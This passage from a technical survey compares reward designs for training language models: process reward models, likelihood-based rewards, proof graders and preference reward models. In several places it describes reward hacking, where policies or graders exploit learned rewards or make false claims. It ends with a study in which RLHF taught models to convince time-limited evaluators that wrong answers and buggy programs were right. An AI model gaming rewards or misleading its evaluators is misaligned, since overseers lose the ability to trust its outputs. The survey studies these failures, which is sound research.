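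Finally, we can infer little about how GRPO uses data from a result about the amount of data. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight responses has a 92 per cent chance of containing no success, in which case the group provides no training signal. Jia and colleagues also prove that if the learner can sample continuations or query a verifier, the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward. Step rewards can therefore be computed from outcomes, but only where some continuations succeed.

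### Step scores when every response fails

Agrawal and colleagues found that such groups are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model earned no reward on 45.6 per cent of the prompts in MATH and 82.9 per cent in a harder set. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.9 and 78.2 per cent.

VeriGate uses a PRM only for groups in which the checker rejects every response. Each step in these responses gets the sum of the PRM's scores from that step onward, and the trainer normalises these sums over all the steps in the group. If the checker accepts some responses and rejects others, training is ordinary GRPO, so the PRM can never reverse the checker's ranking of a right response above a wrong one to the same prompt.

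Suppose two wrong responses have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores of the steps after it gives sums of 2.4, 1.5, 0.7 for the better response and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 for the worse one. Normalizing all six sums together gives advantages of about 1.86, 0.72, −0.30 and −0.42, −0.80, −1.06. The better response's last step loses probability even though the PRM scored it 0.7, because its sum includes no later scores. Filler that the PRM scores highly would also raise the sums of all the steps before it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if the policy shifts every sum in the group by the same amount or scales them all by the same factor, but filler in one response doesn't affect all the sums equally.

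They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with several rewards, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The last column averages the scores they report on six benchmarks:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, GRPO | 71.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Checker, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 71.8 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| PRM alone, one score per response | 31.2 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| The same PRM score, only when all responses fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
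| PRM alone, step by step | 67.7 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

Training on the PRM alone did great damage, which the gate prevented. It is much less certain that the gated PRM improves on the checker alone. The paper's headline improvement of about 20 per cent is an average of relative gains. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO, and most of the 3.0 points come from one benchmark, AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points, and training on the PRM alone lowered accuracy by only about one point.

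To test whether the policies had exploited the PRM used in training, Agrawal and colleagues scored their responses with a second PRM not used in training. The policy trained on the PRM alone averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 on the training PRM and 0.14 on the second. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence of better reasoning with VeriGate, but fewer than 2 per cent of either policy's answers in this test were right, so the test mostly compares the quality of failed solutions.

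*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores on every prompt. Its method, PROGRS, averages a PRM's step scores over each response and subtracts a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. It adds the result to the GRPO advantage as a bonus, but for wrong responses it first subtracts the average score of the wrong responses in the group. In one example, the policy was asked for the maximum of an expression in four variables. It assumed that the variables were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM scored its fluent reasoning 0.736. The group's wrong responses averaged 0.643, so the bonus fell to 0.093.

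With eight responses per prompt, PROGRS raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 74.9 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 68.4 for training on outcomes alone. Without the subtraction, the model reached 67.8. Across all six benchmarks, PROGRS averaged 35.6, compared with 30.7 for outcomes alone, 32.2 without the subtraction and 32.5 without the penalty for abrupt changes. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe the subtraction as the main safeguard, but removing the penalty lowered the average about as much.

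They also argue that the subtraction removes noise without changing the expected update. This would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every response, but they subtract it only from wrong ones, which lowers the reward for being wrong and so changes the expected update. If the right responses in the example averaged 0.8, their lead in the PRM bonus would grow from 0.157 to 0.8 after the subtraction. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger reward for right answers, which a trainer could supply without a PRM. Consistent with this, subtracting the whole group's average, which leaves the lead at 0.157, gave 63.8 per cent on MATH-500 with four responses per prompt, while PROGRS gave 74.1.

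With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the results were mixed. PROGRS beat the outcome-only runs on MATH-500, scoring 81.5 per cent, but it scored 57.0 per cent on AMC, where one of those runs scored 66.0. In the smaller runs of both studies, the PRM had more than four times as many parameters as the policy, so the policy may have been learning partly from a more capable model. A developer training the strongest model available would have no such PRM to use.

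### Training a PRM on both kinds of label

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tried to improve the PRM itself by combining a small number of human step labels with many outcome labels. An ordinary PRM judges each partial solution separately, so a final-answer label has no direct bearing on its earlier judgments. Their model predicts two probabilities for each step. The *break* probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the *repair* probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it corrects an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

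$$p_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,p_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(1-p_{t-1}),\qquad p_0=1.$$

Suppose the baker's solution has probability $p=0.98$ of being sound up to the division. For "18 ÷ 3 = 5", the model predicts a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, so $p$ falls to about 0.10. If the next step were "Wait, 18 ÷ 3 is 6", with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, $p$ would recover to about 0.82. Step labels train the values of $p_t$ in the middle of a solution, and the outcome label trains the last one. Since the last value depends on all the earlier probabilities, training on the outcome label adjusts those too.

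The researchers used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. They ran four tests on versions of the model trained on each kind of label. These included beam search, where the PRM is used repeatedly to select which partial solutions to continue, and ProcessBench, which tests whether it can identify errors in a solution. For reinforcement learning, they followed VeriGate's rule of using the PRM only when every response is wrong.

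| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Adding step labels to outcome labels raises best-of-N scores by only 0.2 points, which supports the Qwen team's view that best-of-N is a poor test of step-level judgment. Step labels help much more with finding errors and training a policy.

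Plain GRPO without a PRM reached 63.0, so adding a PRM trained on either kind of label alone produced a worse policy. With an ordinary PRM trained only on the step labels, the policy scored 59.0, slightly below its 59.2 before any reinforcement learning. The gate limits when a PRM can do harm, but the PRM's mistakes still affect training on hard problems. The combined labels gave a 2.4-point gain over GRPO, all of it from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3 to 38.9 per cent. The average on the other five benchmarks was slightly lower than with GRPO.

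### Accuracy and sound reasoning can diverge

The largest recent gain from step rewards came from a very small model, without a PRM. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward is the share of a response's steps that match the calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Training on this reward alone gave 63.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.8 per cent when only the final answer was rewarded. When the two were mixed, with the process reward weighted at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, accuracy was 61.1, 57.4 and 49.3 per cent respectively.

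Each figure comes from a single run. The process reward uses the whole reference solution, while the outcome reward uses only its last number. The process reward also takes many values between 0 and 1, so the five responses in a group rarely tie. The experiment shows that a small model can benefit from a detailed reference solution, but it doesn't separate the effect of scoring steps from the effect of having more information and fewer ties. A reward of this kind would also give a lower score to a valid solution that uses a different method.

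The process reward improved the model's answers but not its reasoning. Palandye and colleagues state in their abstract that the process reward led to more valid steps, but their table shows the reverse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22 per cent of the process-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40 per cent after outcome training and 56 per cent for the original model. The process-trained model wrote longer solutions, which often contradicted themselves. Giving the outcome a tenth of the weight raised validity to 60 per cent but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The sample is small, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that rewarding a model for matching steps may not make its reasoning coherent.

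Early researchers hoped process rewards would improve safety as well as accuracy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that step labels are safer because they directly reward reasoning that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues add that judging each action separately gives a system no incentive to tamper with later feedback, but they caution that written steps may not reflect the computation inside the model. Rewarding those steps may make them less reliable evidence of how the model reached its answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders do not see the reasoning.

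## Why open-ended tasks have no outcome reward

A trainer can derive step rewards from outcomes only if the task has an outcome reward. The baker's problem has one because it meets three conditions. Checking a response against the stored answer of 24 dollars is enough to tell whether it is right, a program can do the check with almost no compute, and everyone who can do arithmetic accepts the result.

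A condolence letter fails the first condition. Suppose a dataset contains a letter that a skilled writer sent to a friend whose father had died. Most readers would agree that the letter is good, and that one with the father's name wrong is bad. But we can't tell whether a different letter is right by comparing it with the stored one, because a letter with different memories and wording can be just as good.

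The main difficulty with medical advice is that checking a response takes medical knowledge and a careful reading of every claim. A physician can often say what someone with crushing chest pain should do, and other physicians would agree. But a response can repeat nearly every sentence of the physician's answer and give ten times the right dose, or share no sentence with it and be correct.

One editor can accept a poem and another reject it without either making a mistake, and comparing the poem with a stored one could not settle the disagreement. Averaging the editors' scores produces a number, but that number depends on which editors are on the panel.

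### Proofs and word limits

Outcome rewards have worked best in mathematics and code, but some reasoning tasks, such as writing proofs, can't be graded by their final answer. If the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, every attempt ends with the same conclusion, so a check of the last line would accept all of them. Comparing attempts with a stored proof doesn't help much, since a theorem can have many valid proofs.

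In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs without a reference solution. Their grading guide assigns 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. The grader lists any problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score $s'$. If it follows the required format, its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the experts' score.

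A grader can exploit this reward. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a grader that falsely claims a step is missing and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. The researchers therefore had experts score the grader's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also supplied part of the reward, this increase is weak evidence on its own that the analyses improved.

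The model that writes the proofs must also grade them. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof is fatally flawed, the model can earn 0.24 for a self-assessment that reports the flaws, but earns 0 if it claims the proof is correct. A correct proof that the model also grades as correct earns 1.

As the proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, and the grader needs new training labels. Shao and colleagues have the grader analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof is labelled with that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof is labelled 1. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure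 replaced human labelling entirely.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revising the proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the chosen proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grader. They show that a learned grader can provide a useful outcome reward for proofs.

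If the policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it exactly. A proof of the same theorem in ordinary language has only a fallible grader. Shao and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs and also solved five of the six Olympiad problems.

A program can check the instruction "use under 100 words" by counting, even though following it takes no reasoning. But the count covers only one requirement of the task, so a policy rewarded only for the count could answer every request with a single word and still receive full reward.

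Whether a proof counts as verifiable depends on the definition. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls a task verifiable if its correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. A proof in ordinary prose would be verifiable under this definition, because logic settles whether it is valid. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the answer, so the same proof would be unverifiable. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) uses reading-comprehension and medical exam questions, which are also borderline because their short answers are objectively right or wrong but can take many forms.

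The choice of reward depends mainly on whether a task has a practical test that competent judges would accept, rather than on whether it involves reasoning. As tests improve, more tasks can qualify. A better grader could make outcome rewards usable for more medical advice, because physicians often agree on what is correct, but it wouldn't do the same for poems, because there is no agreed verdict for it to learn.

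### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference more probable

Even when a task has no uniquely correct answer, a dataset can contain good answers, such as the skilled writer's letter. A response is unlikely to match that letter word for word, so rewarding only exact matches would almost always give a reward of 0. Some researchers instead reward the policy for reasoning that makes the dataset's answer more probable.

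VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, starts from the ordinary outcome reward. Let a response consist of written reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $a$, and suppose that only one string, the reference $a^*$, counts as right. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

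For a given piece of reasoning, the average reward over all possible answers is the probability that the policy writes the reference answer. The trainer can therefore place the reference answer after the reasoning and have the policy compute its probability in a single pass, without sampling or checking an answer. If the policy would write the reference answer, "24", in four out of five attempts after some reasoning, a checker returns 1 or 0 depending on which answer is sampled, while VeriFree always gives 0.8. VeriFree's updates are the same on average but less noisy.

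VeriFree's update makes good reasoning more probable and also trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning. The answer training is weighted by the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer given the reasoning. In the paper's example, the reasoning reaches a total of 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. Training on the reference answer at full weight would teach the policy to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7.

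The researchers trained on about 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent, compared with 65.9 for training with the model-based checker from *General-Reasoner*. With two smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. The derivation assumes a single correct string, although the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 8/5 and 1.6. But adding other correct forms of the answers in a mathematics dataset improved results only slightly, so one reference seems to work well enough when answers are short.

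### Why long texts need a logarithm

Suppose the stored letter has 300 tokens, and after some reasoning the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The whole letter's probability is their product, about $5\times10^{-91}$. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.55 makes the letter more than a trillion times as probable, but still only about $10^{-78}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both numbers to zero, so VeriFree would give both pieces of reasoning the same reward and could not train the policy to favor the better one.

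The two log-probabilities, which add up over the tokens, are about −208 and −179, a difference that a trainer can easily use.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids the product in another way, by averaging the token probabilities. In the paper's example, a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.537 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score the reference gets without any reasoning, so that the reward measures what the reasoning adds. Across seven benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 53.6 after training with RLPR, 52.0 with the *General-Reasoner* checker and 49.4 with the paper's reproduction of VeriFree.

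Averaging token probabilities over a long text can hide a large drop in the probability of the token that matters most. Suppose the reference is 300 tokens of medical advice, and bad reasoning lowers the probability of the right drug's name from 0.9 to 0.001. The average probability falls by only 0.003, while the log-probability falls by 6.8.

Tang and colleagues use the logarithm in their method, JEPO. Their aim is to raise the policy's overall chance of writing the reference, averaged over all the reasoning it might produce. The logarithm of that average is hard to optimise directly from samples, so they maximise a lower bound:

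$$\log\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

The two sides can differ a lot. For example, if one piece of reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.002, the logarithm of the average is about −0.9, but the average of the logarithms is about −3.2. JEPO narrows this gap by averaging the probabilities over several samples, usually four, before taking the logarithm.

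JEPO also trains on the reference, and unlike VeriFree it doesn't reduce the total weight of that training when all the sampled reasoning makes the reference improbable. Tang and colleagues found that a low weight on this training worked best for short answers and a high weight for long ones. On a set of mathematical proofs, models of 8 and 70 billion parameters gave unseen reference proofs a higher likelihood when trained with JEPO than with SFT. Without direct training on the reference, JEPO levelled off at a lower likelihood. Tang and colleagues didn't grade any proofs that the models wrote, so the result doesn't show whether JEPO improves those too.

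### A comparison on short and long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. It used two mathematics datasets with short answers and two datasets with long answers: NuminaProof, which contains about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, which contains about as many responses to general instructions. The SFT baseline learned to write the reference answer without reasoning first.

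They also measured *perplexity*, which falls as the probability of the reference rises. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. These are the results for the Llama model on MATH, first when it always took the most probable token and then when it sampled its answers:

| Training reward | Solved, most probable token (%) | Solved, sampled (%) | Perplexity |
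|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.29 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 |
| SFT without reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 |

Models trained with the different rewards performed about equally well when they always chose the most probable token, but those trained with log-probability rewards solved fewer problems when their answers were sampled. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that log-probability rewards make the model spread probability more evenly, because they heavily penalise it for giving the reference answer a very low probability. This lowers perplexity but makes a sampled answer more likely to be wrong.

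On long answers there was no checker to compare with, so they measured only how well each model predicted the references. The reasoning lengths include a few formatting tokens, which is why SFT has a length of 5. The figures are again for the Llama model:

| Training reward | NuminaProof: perplexity | NuminaProof: reasoning tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
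| None (the original model) | 3.62 | 474.0 | 3.85 | 134.2 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 469.6 | 4.84 | 58.6 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 3.05 | 9.1 | 2.59 | 9.1 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9.1 | 2.56 | 14.2 |
| Log-probability per token | 3.06 | 9.0 | 2.57 | 14.1 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34.1 | 2.57 | 14.8 |
| SFT without reasoning | 3.04 | 5.0 | 2.56 | 5.0 |

The model learned nothing from VeriFree's reward on the proofs, as expected from the arithmetic for long texts. The log-probability rewards improved its predictions, but only to the level of SFT, and the written reasoning almost disappeared, so reinforcement learning had in effect turned into SFT. On NuminaProof, the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including the formatting. The Qwen model's reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to 5.

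The reasoning became shorter partly because, even before training, the model's responses to a given question tended to give the reference a higher log-probability when their reasoning was shorter. Training therefore favoured shorter reasoning. The same was true on MATH, but there the reasoning length recovered after an initial drop.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways of preserving the reasoning. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both kept the reasoning from getting as short, but made the references less probable. The third method first trained the model to write references after its own reasoning, to adapt it to having reasoning there. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of SFT.

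They offer two possible explanations for the difference between long and short answers. When useful reasoning has to be long, it may take longer to learn because the reward doesn't show which of its many tokens helped. Or the model may do the necessary computation internally while it writes a long answer, and so need less reasoning beforehand. They also point out that Tang and colleagues, who did beat SFT on proofs, trained about ten times as long with larger batches, so JEPO may need much more computation to learn useful reasoning for long answers.

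### One reference among many good answers

The number of acceptable answers may also matter, although neither group isolated its effect. All these rewards measure how well the reasoning predicts one stored text. In the baker's problem, reasoning that reaches 24 leaves almost no doubt about the stored answer, but a good plan for a condolence letter still leaves open which memories the writer chose and how they worded each sentence.

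Suppose the stored letter recalls a fishing trip. A plan to write about the father's kindness to his neighbours may lead to an equally good letter, but it makes the fishing letter less probable than having no plan would. Training would then discourage that plan. Across many prompts, this would favour plans with few specifics, or no written plan. That would fit the shrinking reasoning in the 2026 comparison, but it doesn't explain why reasoning on MATH also became shorter at first.

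Testing with perplexity has the same limitation, because perplexity also depends only on the reference text. The MATH results show that it can be misleading. SFT predicted the references much better than training on exact matches did, with a perplexity of 2.63 against 13.87, but solved only about a third as many problems. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on another mathematics dataset, where training with a checker raised accuracy without making the reference answers more likely. They attribute this to the checker accepting many forms of an answer, so that the total probability of correct answers can rise while that of the reference form doesn't. The finding that log-probability rewards merely match SFT on long texts is therefore about how well the models predict references, and nobody in that comparison judged whether the texts themselves had improved.

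Storing more references for each prompt would help only if they covered a large share of the good answers. Tang and colleagues note that adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers already takes too much computation in general, and a letter has far more acceptable versions than a formula. To reward a good letter that differs from the stored one, a trainer needs a way to compare the quality of the two letters.

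## Reward models trained on preferences

People can often tell which of two condolence letters is better even when they can't say what makes one good. A preference reward model learns from many such choices to score a single letter.

### From a choice to a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses one. The reward model gives each response a score, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the scores into the probability of that choice. If $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, then

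$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the model gives the letter about the fishing trip a score of 2 and the letter about the father's kindness a score of 1. It then predicts a 0.73 probability that an annotator will choose the fishing letter. If the annotator does, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chooses the other letter, the loss is 1.31, and the update lowers the fishing letter's score relative to the other's. According to Lambert, the usual reward model is a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into one number, and developers normally train it for one pass over the data.

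The difference between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, which isn't the same as how much better it is. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the fishing letter, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. If 60 do, it is lowest when they differ by about 0.41. But if all 100 prefer a letter because the other has a small spelling mistake, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and only the limits of the model and its training keep the difference from growing further.

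The scores also have no zero point. Adding 5 to both letters' scores gives 7 and 6, and the probability and the loss stay at 0.73 and 0.31. Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. A poor letter may therefore score 6 while an excellent poem scores 1. Training on these preferences doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, even though a single network produces them all.

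This doesn't affect best-of-N, GRPO or the KL-penalised objective, which only compare responses to the same prompt. But it rules out a fixed threshold, such as accepting every response that scores above 3, and it means a rising average score can't show whether the responses are good in absolute terms.

### From simulated agents to chatbots

Paul Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People compared pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour. The method added up the learned rewards of the steps in each segment and compared the two sums using the Bradley–Terry formula, as explained in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods. Giving 5,000 labels took people about five hours, which would cost around 36 dollars at the US minimum wage.

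In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learned rewards as a general research direction. They argued that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want, so a system should learn the reward by interacting with them and then optimise it.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They asked people to choose between summaries, trained a reward model on the choices, and used PPO to train a policy to score highly under that model. They designed these steps to be repeated, with new comparisons that include summaries from the current policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues produced InstructGPT by using the same kind of training to make GPT-3 follow a wide range of written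 instructions.

### How far a policy can follow the score

A reward model trained on preferences is an imperfect substitute for the people who made the choices. *Over-optimisation* begins when further training keeps raising the reward model's score but lowers the quality that people care about. Measuring it with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They called its score the gold reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies.

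They measured how far each policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation. Because the scores have no zero point, they shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0. The gold reward then followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

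The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d=2$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. With about 22,000 responses, $d$ is 3 and the gold reward falls to 0.75, although the chosen response scores higher on the proxy.

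Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 responses and confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

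Random error in the proxy alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, where the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 above average on gold. The policy's gold reward therefore rises half as fast as its proxy score, but it never falls. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be of a different kind among the responses it scores highest, for instance because those responses are unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

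The gold reward was a model's score and labelled every pair without noise, so the exact curves may not hold for human preferences. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape of curve as in reinforcement learning when methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length changed the results but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

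### How much the number of comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The reason is easiest to see if the responses' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $n$ draws exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, so it can't be used to identify a response better than the best of those, which gives the limit in $M$. Picking the best of $n$ responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of about $\log n$, which gives the limit in $K$.

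They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in peak gold reward and $\log M$ 99.0 per cent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two. It clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. Returns therefore diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

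The formula also implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by only about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting or reweighting responses that a fixed policy had already generated. They haven't yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

### Remedies

A KL penalty is the standard precaution, but it may help only by stopping the policy earlier. In the 2022 experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may be sensitive to their training settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the harm from using a proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The two results are compatible, since a penalty can keep the policy out of the region where the proxy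 fails without making the proxy more accurate there. Someone still has to choose the penalty's strength, and they can't locate the gold reward's peak from the proxy's score alone.

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately hold up better than ensembles whose members share a pre-trained model and differ only in fine-tuning. But even separately pre-trained ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking, because their members share some faults. Similarly, the scores of Choudhury's process reward models all rose together as the policy got worse. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an alternative that needs less compute, averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, which made scores more reliable on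 unfamiliar responses. *PIRA* (2025) argues that many of these methods are complex and hard to use in practice.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the current policy's responses, as with ORMs and PRMs. But a preference model needs people to keep supplying new comparisons, and retraining helps only if they can recognise the new mistakes.

### When evaluators can't check the work

Annotators often have little time and no reference answer to check against. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether training on preferences under these conditions makes a policy more convincing without making it more correct. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could also check the evaluators' judgments.

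In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using a reward model trained either on people's judgments of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it if the programs passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the evaluators checked code in a pilot study.

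The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with the passage at hand and three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether a response came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted, on problems that both versions of the model got wrong:

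| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | False-positive rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

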